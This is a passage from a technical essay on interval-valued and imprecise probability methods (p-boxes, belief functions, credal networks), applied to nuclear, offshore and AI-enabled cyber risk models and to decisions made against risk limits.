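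P-boxes can also combine an interval with a distribution. In one of Ferson's examples, a number between 0.2 and 0.3 multiplies a lognormal variable with a median of 5 and a typical spread of about 20%. The product is below 1 half the time if the number is 0.2 and about 2% of the time if it is 0.3, so the probability of a product below 1 lies between 2% and 50%. A simulation that uses a uniform distribution for the number gives about 15%. An analyst needs only a few percentiles or limits to build a p-box, but the box doesn't show which curves inside it are believable. It also includes distributions that no expert believes, such as one with half its probability at exactly 1%, and these often determine its limits.

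Belief functions, from the work of Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, let an analyst assign probability to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them. Suppose harm can be absent, moderate or severe, and the analyst assigns a "mass" of 0.5 to "absent", 0.3 to "moderate or severe", and the remaining 0.2 to all three together. The belief in an event is the total mass of the groups that lie wholly inside it, and its plausibility is the total mass of the groups that overlap it. These serve as the event's lower and upper probabilities. Severe harm therefore has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.5, while "some harm" has a belief of 0.3 and a plausibility of 0.5.

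This suits evidence that shows something will go wrong without showing how badly. It is less general than a credal set because, as Sangalli and colleagues note, some consistent sets of intervals have no matching masses.

Dempster's rule, which the theory uses to combine two sources, can also hide a conflict between them. It multiplies the masses, discards every impossible combination, and scales up the rest. In an example adapted from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one expert gives 99% to "absent" and 1% to "severe", and another gives 99% to "moderate" and 1% to "severe". "Severe" is the only outcome both consider possible, so the rule discards 99.99% of the product and assigns severe harm a probability of 1, even though both experts considered it very unlikely. An analyst who uses the rule should at least report how much it discards.

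Model averaging deals with doubts about the graph. One commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* objected that a chain in which every step must succeed pushes the answer down, and suggested taking a weighted average of the results from several different models. In the running example, the original graph has no arrow from C to S and gives a risk of 1.75%. Suppose a rival graph has the arrow, and the safeguard fails 40% of the time when the model is dangerous. The risk is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.175 = 2.8%. The average is 1.96% if the rival graph gets a weight of 20%, which passes the 2% limit, and 2.07% if it gets 30%, which fails. Nobody has evidence for choosing between those weights. A reader who sees only the average also can't tell that the graphs disagree.

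It is also possible to keep the credal network and pick one member of the set. Lukasiewicz (2000), in *Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy*, calls the analyst who keeps the whole set cautious and the one who picks a member credulous, since the chosen distribution might be wrong. The advantage of picking one is that ordinary Bayesian network software can do the rest. He selects the distribution with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability:

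H(p) = −Σ p(ω) log p(ω),

where the sum runs over every complete combination of events ω. The idea goes back to Laplace's rule of treating possibilities as equal when there is no reason to prefer one.

Maximising the entropy of the whole network at once has odd effects. In Lukasiewicz's example, a burglary may set off an alarm, and the alarm may lead a man's daughter to phone him. He knows only the probability that she calls if she hears the alarm. The probability that a burglary sets off the alarm is then 1/2 if she calls half the time she hears it and 1/3 if she always or never does, even though her calling has no effect on the alarm. Lukasiewicz avoids this by working through the variables from causes to effects, fixing each one's probabilities before moving to the next.

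For a yes-or-no variable, maximum entropy chooses the value in the interval that is closest to 0.5. In the running example, it gives 0.5 for C, 0.4 for S and 0.3 for harm given both, so the probability of harm is 6%. That is more than three times the 1.75% from the midpoints and close to the upper bound of 7.2%. In a model of rare events, most intervals lie below 0.5, so the method tends to pick their upper ends. An analyst might welcome the caution, but a reader who saw only the 6% couldn't tell that it came from the rule.

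## What have credal networks shown in engineering risk studies?

A few engineering studies have applied credal networks to real installations, where at least some of the inputs come from measurements and failure records. In 2004, Alessandro Antonucci and two colleagues used a credal network to assess the hazard from debris flows, torrents of mud and rock that heavy rain can set off in mountain valleys. Later applications include house fires, railways and military questions on which experts disagree. Two studies, of a nuclear power station and of offshore oil tanks, report enough figures for readers to follow the intervals from input to output.

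### Flooding at a nuclear power station

*Robust vulnerability analysis of nuclear facilities subject to external hazards* (Tolo, Patelli and Beer, 2016) estimates how likely flooding and equipment failures are to expose the spent nuclear fuel at Sizewell B, on the coast of eastern England. The fuel is stored in a cooled pool, which holds enough water to cover it for 24 hours without cooling. The fuel becomes exposed only if the pool loses its cooling, the staff fail to top up the water, and no help arrives from outside. The study's network has 63 nodes, covering weather, sea defences, power supplies and human error.

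For sea level and storm surges, Tolo and colleagues took the 5th and 95th percentiles of the UK's climate projections as the ends of their intervals. For structures, they put small margins around the design values, giving the drains a capacity of between 281 and 309 mm of rain a day. For equipment, they used ranges from published failure data, such as a failure probability between 0.48% and 30% for the emergency hydrants. They kept precise probabilities for human error because there were not enough data to improve that part of the network.

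A physical model converts a range for a physical quantity into an interval for a probability. The drains fail if rainfall exceeds their capacity, and a distribution for extreme rainfall gives the chance of failure at any capacity. Over the range of possible capacities, that chance is lowest at 309 mm and highest at 281 mm, which gives the two ends of the interval. Similar calculations give the chance that waves come over the sea wall or that the tide covers the access road. Once every node has a probability or an interval, an exact algorithm computes the bounds.

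For 2010–2039, the probability that the fuel becomes exposed is between 3.3 and 11.6 in a billion. For 2070–2099, it is between 9.1 and 297 in a billion. The upper end of the second interval is 33 times the lower, but the whole interval is below about one in a million, the level under which Tolo and colleagues treat a risk as negligible.

The same bounds do not show whether the risk is growing, because the two intervals overlap slightly and so allow for a small fall. The overlap may come from the kind of artificial width that arises in comparing two policies, since the sea wall and the drains are the same in both periods. Bounds on the difference between the periods might well show an increase.

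The hydrants have the widest probability interval of any equipment, but this seems to have little effect on the result. Most of the risk comes from floods that reach the station, and such a flood can disable the hydrants anyway. If the cooling fails in 2070–2099, the probability that the fuel becomes exposed is between 0.9% and 11.2%, almost the same as the probability that water covers the access road and keeps fire engines out (0.9% to 11.0%). An operator could therefore learn from the network that the road matters, even without knowing the exact risk.

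The upper bound also depends on choices that no interval represents. A tenth of the projected sea levels lie outside the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the study used only a medium scenario for greenhouse gas emissions. Other simplifications make the bound too high. For example, the study left out how waves change as they approach the shore. According to the paper, modelling these changes should lower the upper bound noticeably.

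The assumption of independence matters more. In the network, the probability that all four emergency diesel generators fail without a flood is between 8 and 81 in a billion. This range assumes that the generators fail independently, which implies that each one fails about 1% to 1.7% of the time. If the analyst assumes nothing about how the failures are related, the Fréchet upper bound on the probability of losing all four is 1.7%, about 200,000 times the network's upper bound.

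After the station closes and stops generating its own power, assuming that its four diesel generators always fail together could be enough to overturn the conclusion that the risk is negligible. Multiplying the 1.7% probability of generator failure by the network's upper probabilities of losing the station's substation (0.57%), the hydrants (30%) and the access road (11%) gives a probability of exposure of about 3 in a million. Nobody thinks the generators always fail together, and the graph already includes flooding as a common cause, but the conclusion still depends on assuming independence as well as on the intervals.

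### Human error on offshore oil installations

*Robust data-driven human reliability analysis using credal networks* (Morais, Estrada-Lugo and colleagues, 2021) estimated the probability and consequences of human error when floating installations release gas from their oil tanks. Installations that store crude oil in their hulls have to do this to relieve pressure. If the wind is weak or blows the wrong way, the gas can trip the detectors and force an emergency shutdown, or reach a spark and catch fire. The main protection is the crew, who must check the weather, warn other teams and stop any work that could produce sparks.

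Most of their probabilities come from a database of 238 major accidents in various industries, which records whether each of 53 factors and errors was present. To fill in a row of a probability table, they took the accidents with that row's combination of factors and calculated how often the error occurred. For example, 67 accidents involved none of the three factors that they thought might make an operator misread the wind. Somebody missed an observation in 8 of those 67, so the row gets a probability of 12%.

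Many rows of the probability tables match no accident. For example, the chance of misjudging whether lightning is coming depends on four factors, which gives 16 rows, and five of them are empty. A common approach is to enter 50% in an empty row, which can make a rare error look common. Morais and colleagues instead entered the vacuous interval, 0 to 1, and kept precise probabilities in the other rows.

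The five empty rows barely affect the result for lightning, which lies between 3.4% and 4.2%. The combinations they describe occur in less than 1% of cases, by the network's own figures. Other errors have much wider bounds. The probability that the crew fail to suspend spark-producing work is between 16% and 63%, and the probability of an emergency shutdown is between 0.006% and 13.4%. An engineer could use that last interval to justify either redesigning the vents or leaving them as they are.

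Morais and colleagues also looked for the most important errors and conditions by assuming each was present and recomputing the bounds. If the operator misreads the tank pressure, the probability of a mistake with the vent valve is between 18.6% and 43.2%. If the operator fails to warn the other teams properly, it is between 0.9% and 10.4%. These intervals do not overlap, so misreading the pressure clearly matters more. But a bad decision about whether to vent gives 11.8% to 36.2%, which overlaps with the interval for misreading the pressure, so the intervals alone do not establish which of those two errors matters more.

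When intervals overlapped, the factor with the highest upper bound was chosen. This rule tends to favour factors with little data. For the task of checking for boats and helicopters, it selects bad ambient conditions, whose interval is wide because many rows are empty. A rule based on the highest lower bound would select insufficient skills instead.

Burning droplets falling from the flare, the stack where the installation burns off gas, raise the probability of fire more than any other factor. If droplets fall, the probability of fire is between 29 and 207 in a million, and no other factor takes it above 20 in a million. This result, apparently the most decisive in the study, seems to come from how the table for fire was filled in. Multiplying the bounds given droplets by the probability of droplets, about 0.3%, gives roughly the overall bounds on fire, so almost all the fire risk in the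 network must come from droplets.

The network also assigns fire a probability of exactly zero if the crew fail to stop spark-producing work or if explosion-proof equipment fails. Neither figure can be right, since both precautions are meant to prevent fires. Presumably no recorded fire matched those conditions, and the calculation then treated the zeros as certain.

Treating counts as exact causes a similar problem in the rows for lightning, several of which have an error probability of exactly zero because no matching accident involved the error. If only one accident matched such a row, Walley's formula with s = 2 would give the interval [0, 0.67]. Results also jump when new data arrive, because the first accident to match an empty row changes its interval from [0, 1] to exactly 0 or exactly 1. Widening each row's interval according to its number of accidents would avoid both problems but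 would also widen the final bounds.

A more basic problem is that the database contains only major accidents, so it shows how often an error was present in those accidents. Morais and colleagues interpret their 15.9% for misreading the wind as 159 mistakes in every thousand readings. But an error that appears in 16% of accidents may be far rarer in ordinary work, just as faulty wiring is more common among houses that have burned down than among all houses. Several of their error probabilities are well above the usual 0.01% to 1%. They attribute this mainly to the working conditions that the network takes into account, but using only accident data could also explain it, and none of the network's intervals account for that.

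A second graph merged some similar tasks. It had fewer empty rows, so its bounds were narrower, and most of them lay inside the earlier ones. However, the most influential step in deciding whether to vent changed from misreading the wind to misjudging lightning. Neither graph's intervals showed that this ranking depended on how the analyst divided up the tasks.

### How the widths compare

| Question | Main source of width | Bounds | Highest divided by lowest | Did the bounds settle it? |
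|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the risk to Sizewell's fuel negligible in 2070–2099? | Climate projections, 5th to 95th percentile | 9.1 to 297 in a billion | 33 | Yes, if the independence assumptions hold |
| Is that risk higher than in 2010–2039? | The same | 3.3 to 11.6 in a billion, then 9.1 to 297 | 3.5, then 33 | No, the intervals overlap |
| How often do operators mishandle the vent valve? | Empty rows, 0 to 1 | 10.1% to 17.8% | 1.8 | No limit to compare it with |
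| How probable is an emergency shutdown? | Empty rows, 0 to 1 | 0.006% to 13.4% | about 2,200 | No |
| What matters most for fire? | Empty rows, 0 to 1 | 29 to 207 in a million with droplets, at most 20 with any other factor | 7 with droplets | Yes, but the table for fire is doubtful |

The width of the input intervals is a poor guide to the width of the output intervals. The offshore network contains many vacuous intervals, but some of its results are narrower than anything in the running example, which has no vacuous intervals. At Sizewell, the intervals for structures are mostly within a few percent of the design values, but the final upper bound is 33 times the lower bound because end-of-century climate projections are so uncertain.

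Other studies add more to the methods than to this comparison. Estrada-Lugo, Tolo and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo credal networks for inference with probability intervals*, illustrate a faster algorithm with numerical examples of a fire-protection system and a railway system. Rafiee, Shishebori and Patelli (2024), in *A risk assessment of a gas pressure reduction station system with confidence*, combine a credal network with belief functions because data on such plants are scarce. In security, analysts have applied both approaches to the vulnerability of critical infrastructure to attack and found them largely equivalent for predicting effects from causes. Misuri, Khakzad and colleagues (2020), in *Corrigendum to “Tackling uncertainty in security assessment of critical infrastructures”*, later corrected the article that compared the two approaches.

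### Checks against outcomes

The offshore study came closest to testing the bounds. Morais and colleagues compared their intervals with the frequency of each error in the accident database, and most of the intervals contained the observed frequency. Mishandling the valve, for instance, had a frequency of 11.8% and an interval of 10.1% to 17.8%. But they had used the same database to fill in the tables, so the comparison mainly checks that the calculation did not distort the data. A better test would be to build the network from some of the accidents and predict the error frequencies in the rest. Records of routine venting would be better still, because they include the many occasions when nothing went wrong.

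The final result at Sizewell cannot be tested this way, because if the probability of exposure is at most 297 in a billion, nobody will observe enough cases to tell whether the bounds are right. Engineers can still check many parts of the model, such as the rainfall distribution, the height that waves reach and how often a generator fails to start, but similar checks cannot show that they have included every route to an accident.

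There is also little sign that anyone has acted on the bounds. Both studies present them as support for decisions, and three of the offshore study's authors worked at Brazil's oil and gas regulator, where the results could have been used. But neither study seems to have led an operator to change an installation. Engineers have been slow to adopt even ordinary Bayesian networks for whole plants, partly because there are few realistic examples at that scale.

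### What the engineers had to work with

Both studies relied on knowledge that an analyst of AI risk mostly lacks. At Sizewell, an equation relates wave height and the wall's slope to the amount of water that comes over the wall. The equation still applies when the sea is higher than anyone has recorded. Nothing comparable relates an AI model's capability to the chance of serious harm.

The offshore study had no such equations for human error, but it had 238 investigated accidents, all classified in the same way. AI developers and regulators could build a similar record of incidents. To get probabilities from it, they would also need to record how often the same conditions led to no harm, which the accident database lacks.

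The Sizewell study also had the advantage of estimates so far below the limit that a factor of 33 did not change the verdict. The bounds on Carlsmith's argument, 1.6% and 12.7%, differ by a factor of only 8, but a limit of one in a million would be far below both and a limit of 5% would fall between them. An analyst who wanted to show that the risk was acceptable would need much lower probabilities, not just a narrower interval around the present ones.

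## What would intervals change in AI risk models?

AI risk analysts usually describe their uncertainty with distributions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) includes enough of its inputs for a reader to work out what intervals would change. The report, which comes mainly from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, presents nine Bayesian networks, each covering one kind of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a state.

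Every network multiplies four quantities: the number of groups that attack in this way, the number of attempts each group makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. An attempt succeeds only if every step succeeds. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

The networks compare attackers who get no real help from AI with attackers who use AI at two levels of capability. The first level, labelled "state of the art" in the results, is now a year old. It is the best AI available in October 2025, when leading systems solved 55% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and 12.5% of BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. The second level is an AI that can solve every task in both sets.

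### From an expert's answers to a distribution

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, and nine took part. For each input, the experts imagined attackers whose AI could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. They gave four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert did this for ten inputs at five levels of difficulty, giving 50 sets of answers. The experts then discussed their answers and answered a second time.

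This took so much work that the other eight scenarios have no human panel. Instead, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five invented experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

The next step turns each set of answers into a curve. For a probability, Murray and colleagues fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For a quantity such as the number of groups, they use a PERT distribution, a similar curve between a lowest value a and a highest value b, with its peak at m and its average fixed at

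μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6.

A simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's curves, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Drawing every value from one expert keeps a pessimist's answers together, which the survey simulation in *Dissolving AI Risk* did not do. The published charts show the mean result and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the results.

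*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that credal networks represent interval-valued beliefs cleanly, but uses Bayesian networks instead, partly because credal calculations can be demanding. That is a weak reason for these models, because the ransomware network is a chain and its bounds are easy to compute. The width of the resulting bounds is a much better reason to hesitate about using credal networks.

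### Ranges instead of fitted curves

In the ransomware scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break in through a known software flaw, steal data, encrypt the originals and demand payment. The researchers give their reasons for each estimate in the version without AI. The low and high ends below are their 5th and 95th percentiles, or products and sums of those percentiles.

| Input | Low end | Most likely | High end | Highest divided by lowest |
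|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that attack in this way | 1 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 | 6.7 |
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% | 3.6 |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% | 3.6 |
| Six further steps, multiplied together | 8.8% | 30% | 58% | 6.6 |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.35m | $0.8m | $1.9m | 5.4 |
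| **Damage per year** | **$29,000** | **about $100m** | **$16.2bn** | **about 560,000** |

An interval from $29,000 to $16.2 billion is too wide to be useful for almost any purpose, and it could still miss the true value because percentiles are not hard limits. The total depends on 13 estimates, counting the six further steps and the two kinds of damage (ransom and recovery costs) individually. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the right value and the misses are independent, the chance that all 13 ranges contain it is only about 25%.

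The analyst can narrow the interval a great deal without fitting a curve, by assuming only that each unknown has a single most likely value and that other values become steadily less likely on both sides. The average must then lie at least halfway from the low end to the peak, and at most halfway from the peak to the high end. For the number of groups, this gives an average between 5.5 and 25, whereas the PERT formula gives the single value 13.5. If the errors in different inputs are also independent, the analyst can multiply the averages.

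| What the analyst assumes about the inputs | Average damage per year |
|---|---|
| Each is at its most likely value | about $100m |
| The PERT formula gives each average, and errors are independent | $162m |
| Each has a single peak at its most likely value, and errors are independent | $5.3m to $2.1bn |
| Each lies in its range | $29,000 to $16.2bn |

The third row is still wide, since its upper bound is 400 times its lower bound, but it is based on claims that an expert might make. Nobody interviewed for a risk model believes that the average is (a + 4m + b)/6, so the second row is exact only because the researchers chose that formula for convenience.

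Intervals would also show more clearly than distributions how the researchers calculated the range for the number of groups. For the low end, they started from 700 criminals or gangs who rent ransomware from others and multiplied by a low guess for each of several shares, such as the share with enough skill and the share that attacks companies of this size. For the high end, they multiplied high guesses. This is the worst-case and best-case arithmetic of a credal network, but they labelled the results, 1 and 40, as the 5th and 95th percentiles. If the errors in those shares were independent, all of them would rarely be low or high together, so the chance of a value beyond either end would probably be far less than 5%.

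### Using totals to rule out corners

Some combinations of values within the ranges conflict with other evidence. With every value at the top of its range, 40 groups each make 500 attempts and 43% succeed, which comes to about 8,500 successful attacks a year. One of the cyber report's sources counts 600 to 800 attacks a month claimed by all ransomware gangs worldwide, or 7,200 to 9,600 a year. One type of gang, using one way in against one size of company, would therefore account for nearly all the ransomware attacks claimed worldwide. With every value at the bottom of its range, a single group succeeds about once in twelve years, which is too rarely to provide an income for ten criminals.

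An analyst can add such knowledge as a constraint on the product of several inputs. Suppose they judge that this scenario accounts for at least 2 and at most 1,000 successful attacks a year. Damage then lies between $0.7 million and $1.9 billion. The interval is still enormous, but its upper bound is now 2,700 times its lower bound, down from 560,000 times, and the analyst has not assumed any curve or independence.

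Such a constraint connects several tables, so a separately specified credal network cannot represent it, and a solver has to handle it as an extra inequality. It also does little to lower the upper bound on damage if the total it limits leaves out most of that damage. Murray and colleagues check their estimate against worldwide ransom payments of $813 million in 2024. Capping ransoms in this scenario at that figure would lower the bound only from $16.2 billion to $13.6 billion, because most of the damage is recovery costs, which ransom totals do not include.

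### An envelope instead of a random expert

Choosing experts at random gives each of the nine the same weight. In the ransomware results, the mean of the human experts' distribution lies above its interquartile range, so fewer than a quarter of the simulated values reach the mean. This can happen when a few answers are far higher than the rest. If eight experts expected damage of $50 million and the ninth expected $2 billion, the mean would be $267 million, which none of them expected. The middle half of the results would all be $50 million, so the interquartile range would not show the disagreement.

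The envelope, from $50 million to $2 billion, would at least show that the experts disagree. But the analyst has to decide whether to take the envelope of each input or of each expert's final result. Suppose one expert gives an attack a 10% chance of success and expects $1 million of damage, while another says 1% and $10 million. Both expect $100,000 of damage per attempt. Separate envelopes for the two inputs allow anything from $10,000 to $1 million, because they can pair one expert's probability with the other's damage estimate. Listing each expert's complete set of tables, as in an extensive specification, avoids this by keeping each expert's estimates together, as sampling one expert at a time was meant to do.

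Individual answers also have problems that an envelope would magnify. For an input that AI was supposed to increase, one expert gave a value one third of the baseline, apparently because they ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability.

The nine experts' stated ranges are not an entirely reliable guide to their uncertainty either. For each expert, Murray and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between how far each best guess was from the group's mean and how wide the expert's range was. An expert who recognises when their view is unusual and widens the range accordingly gets a high correlation. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. For the expert at 0.08, the width of the range was almost unrelated to how far the best guess was from the group's mean.

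There were no right answers to compare with, so this doesn't test accuracy, and a confident outlier may be right. But anyone who turns these ranges into hard limits is relying on a skill that seems to vary a lot between experts.

The experts' fourth number, their confidence in their own range, creates another difficulty. If one expert is 60% confident in a range and another is 95% confident in theirs, an envelope of the two ranges corresponds to neither confidence level. Rescaling them to a common level requires an assumption about the shape of each expert's distribution, which intervals were supposed to avoid. Asking everyone for a range at the same confidence level would be simpler, but Murray and colleagues let experts choose their own because the elicitation protocol they follow recommends this as a way to reduce bias.

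The invented experts present the opposite danger, that intervals will be too narrow. Their probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and they disagreed with one another less. An envelope of five answers from one language model would be narrow partly because the same model produced them all. Eight of the nine scenarios have no human panel to show how much too narrow the envelope would be.

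### Stated dependence instead of independence

The experts estimate the probability of each attack step assuming that the previous one succeeded, so the steps need not be independent. However, the model does treat the number of attackers and the probability of success as independent. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the methodology paper that they do not model a link between the two, although easier attacks should attract more people.

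Suppose attacks are equally likely to be easy or hard, and each group makes one attempt. If attacks are easy, 40 groups try, each with a 12% chance of success. If they are hard, 4 groups try, each with a 2% chance. Multiplying the average number of groups by the average chance gives 1.54 expected successes, but the correct figure is 2.44, more than 50% higher. Separate intervals for the two inputs would already include both cases, so accounting for the link between the inputs would not change the upper bound. But separate intervals would also allow 40 groups to keep attacking with a 2% chance of success, which the analyst may think absurd. A credal network could exclude this combination with arrows from ease of attack to both inputs.

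When attackers have several ways to complete a step, the networks often assume that each succeeds or fails independently. If deceiving an employee and exploiting a software flaw each work 40% of the time, independence puts the chance that at least one works at 64%. Without that assumption, the chance lies between 40%, if both work against the same companies, and 80%, if they never work against the same company. Badly run companies are probably vulnerable to both, so the true figure may well be below 64%. Assuming independence would then overstate the attacker's chances, but it understates them when several safeguards must all fail for the attack to succeed.

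The methodology paper mentions two standard remedies. One is to add a common cause, such as the attacker's skill. The other is to use copulas, which the cyber models leave out for simplicity. The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues finds the same weakness in some models based on FAIR, an established method for pricing cyber risk, because those models treat their inputs as independent or only weakly related. It presents Bayesian networks as an improvement because they can represent such dependence, but they do so only where the modeller draws the arrow and somebody supplies the extra numbers. Intervals can stand in for those numbers until they are available.

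### Routes that the models leave out

Bayesian networks often include a "leak" term, which, like the "other causes" variable added to Carlsmith's argument, accounts for causes the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero throughout. They don't claim to include every route, and they exclude entirely new kinds of attack, which they say would need a different method.

With every step at its most likely value, a ransomware attempt succeeds with probability 6.4%. If the leak had an interval of 0% to 2%, that probability would range from 6.4% to 8.3%. The 2% is no better supported than the zero, but stating it lets a critic see the assumption and ask what would follow from 10%.

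A total that leaves out some routes can safely be read as a lower bound on the risk only if the estimates for the included routes are themselves lower bounds. The estimates in the cyber models are not, because the networks assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, with no working safeguards, and that defenders do not respond with new measures. Both assumptions raise the total. Nobody knows whether they raise it by more or less than the missing routes would add, so the total can't be treated as either a lower or an upper bound.

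A developer who wants to show that the risk is below a limit needs an upper bound in any case, including one for the leak.

### Networks for setting thresholds

AI companies have their own thresholds for cyber risk, but few contain a probability. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, reviewed the companies' safety frameworks and found mostly yes-or-no conditions with undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". Magic is among the exceptions, since it refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. The paper proposes using Bayesian networks to estimate how close an AI system is to a threshold and to update the estimate as evidence arrives, with phishing as the case study.

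Evidence on AI-enabled attacks is sparse, so experts would supply many of the first estimates. Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting each estimate by the expert's confidence and treating the weight as a number of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert thinks that 25% of AI-written phishing messages will get past a filter, with a weight of 10, and 3 out of 20 then do in a test. The new estimate is (10 × 0.25 + 3) / (10 + 20), or 18.3%.

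Walley's model for counts uses the same arithmetic, except that it lets the starting guess vary. If the expert will say only that the share is between 10% and 40%, the new estimate lies between 13.3% and 23.3%. If the analyst also doubts the weight and allows anything from 2 to 50, the range widens to 11.4% to 32.9%. Doubting the weight seems justified, because the weights in this proposal come from experts' confidence, and the correlations among SaferAI's nine experts suggest that some people's confidence is only weakly related to how unusual their answer is.

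Some AI risk assessors already avoid exact probabilities. In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a method that places likelihoods in broad bands. According to Murray and colleagues, the method estimates the likelihood of harm as a product of three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. Bands are easier to fill in than exact numbers, but multiplying them also multiplies their uncertainty. If each of the three factors is known only to within a factor of ten, the product is known only to within a factor of a thousand. An assessor who reports a single band for the result has either made further assumptions or lost some of the uncertainty.

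### Which results would survive?

Totals in dollars would widen most, because they are products of all the other estimates, including quantities with no natural ceiling. The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with the capability of the imagined AI. The probability of a successful attack would widen less, but still a lot. For attackers with October 2025 AI, it ranges from 0.4% to 15% (the 5th and 95th percentiles) in the invented experts' simulated answers. Multiplying the 5th percentiles of the individual steps together gives 0.03%, and multiplying the 95th percentiles gives 51%.

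With an AI that solves every benchmark task, the same multiplication gives 0.15% to 52%. Comparing the two intervals is almost useless for judging whether better AI makes attacks more successful. Most of the width comes from uncertainty about companies' defences, which is the same in both cases, so the analyst should bound the change directly, as in the earlier comparison of two policies. Four of the steps, such as collecting the data and sending it out, were already so likely to succeed that the researchers did not ask how AI would change them. Their true values, whatever they are, cancel when one risk is divided by the other.

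Suppose experts agreed that a given AI would raise the number of groups by a factor of 1.2 to 2 and the chance of getting into the network by a factor of 1 to 1.1, and would affect nothing else. The damage would then rise by a factor of 1.2 to 2.2, whether it started at $29,000 or $16.2 billion. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and think the models are more useful for relative comparisons, such as which risks to tackle first. Bounds on ratios would suit such comparisons better than separate bounds on each total.

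Experts could also agree that an AI that can do everything another can, and more, should be at least as useful to an attacker. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with the AI's capability, but the invented experts sometimes gave a more capable AI a smaller effect. A credal network can rule out such cases by imposing the ordering as an inequality between rows. The analyst would then have to state that the rise in risk with capability is an assumption of the model rather than a finding.

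One published result would probably not hold if the estimates were intervals. For espionage by the most capable states, and for ransomware attacks on large companies, the average risk was lower with October 2025 AI than with none. This was partly because the language model's estimates had AI tools hindering skilled attackers, and partly because its ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Suppose damage without AI is usually $10 million but has a one-in-ten chance of being $100 million, averaging $19 million. If an estimator ignores the rare case and puts the damage with AI at $12 million, the average falls even though the usual damage has risen. As intervals, the two estimates are $10–100 million and exactly $12 million. A reader could see that the low end had risen and the high end had disappeared, and could ask what had ruled out the worst case.

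In November 2025, a month after those simulations, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, as Jackson and colleagues recount. The campaign is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mostly hinders such groups, though one campaign doesn't establish how much harm they cause in a year. An interval running from slight hindrance to substantial help would have allowed for a campaign like this.

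## How can a decision rest on an interval?

A limit on risk is easy to apply to a single number, which is either above or below it. An interval can also contain the limit. If the upper bound is below the limit, every distribution in the credal set makes the release acceptable. If the lower bound is above the limit, every distribution makes it unacceptable. If the limit falls between the bounds, the model does not determine whether the release is acceptable.

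Suppose a regulator allows at most a 1% chance of serious harm, half the limit in the earlier examples. That limit lies between the bounds in the running example, 0.1% and 7.2%, so the bounds don't show whether the release meets it. The developer can look for more evidence or change the design. Someone who has to decide now needs a further rule.

### Which studies could settle it

A study can help only if some possible result would move a bound past the limit. The table shows the bounds on harm if studies fix one or two inputs at the ends of their intervals.

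| Inputs that the studies fix | Bounds if they are at their lowest | Bounds if they are at their highest |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.1% to 2.4% | 0.3% to 7.2% |
| S | 0.1% to 1.8% | 0.4% to 7.2% |
| H | 0.1% to 1.2% | 0.6% to 7.2% |
| C and S | 0.1% to 0.6% | 1.2% to 7.2% |
| C and H | 0.1% to 0.4% | 1.8% to 7.2% |
| S and H | 0.1% to 0.3% | 2.4% to 7.2% |

At least two of the three inputs must be fixed to settle the question, and fixing any two can settle it in either direction. To reach the limit, the original upper bound would have to fall by a factor of 7.2, or the lower bound would have to rise by a factor of 10. The intervals for C, S and H span factors of 3, 4 and 6, so fixing one input can move a bound by a factor of 6 at most, while fixing any two can move it by a factor of 12 or more.

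The value of a study therefore depends on the limit. Under the earlier limit of 2%, a study showing that the safeguard fails only 10% of the time would be enough for approval, because the upper bound would fall to 1.8%. Under the 1% limit, the same study is useful only if the developer can also learn something about C or H. Even two studies may not be enough, since the bounds would be 0.5% and 3% if they put C at 0.4 and S at 0.25.

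A conclusive test of C would be an exception, because it would move the probability of C to 0 or 1, outside its interval. If the model lacks the capability, the risk in this network is zero and no other study is needed. If it has the capability, the bounds on the risk become 0.5% and 12%, and the release is still undecided.

H is the hardest input to study, so a developer seeking approval would probably start with C and S. If tests put the safeguard's failure rate at 25%, the probability of C has to fall below about 13% to bring the upper bound on harm under 1%. Two clean results from a well-understood evaluation could be just enough, as in the earlier calculation. The developer could instead improve the safeguard. Showing that the new failure rate is at most 5.5% would bring the upper bound just below 1% without any new knowledge of C or H.

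### Ranking options whose intervals overlap

Suppose the developer can add a second safeguard that halves P(S). The probability of harm then lies between 0.05% and 3.6%. This interval overlaps the old one, as in the earlier comparison of two policies, even though the safeguard lowers the risk under every distribution in the set.

The overlap comes from comparing different distributions. Any distribution that gives a risk of 3% with the second safeguard gives 6% without it. The analyst can therefore rank the two options with certainty, provided the second safeguard halves P(S). However, the analyst still can't prove that the safer option meets the 1% limit.

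The price of the safeguard can make the ranking uncertain again. If serious harm would cost $1 billion, halving the risk saves between $0.5 million and $36 million on average. At a price of $0.4 million, the safeguard is worth buying under every distribution, and at $40 million it is worth buying under none. At $5 million, it is worth buying under some distributions but not others.

### Rules for choosing

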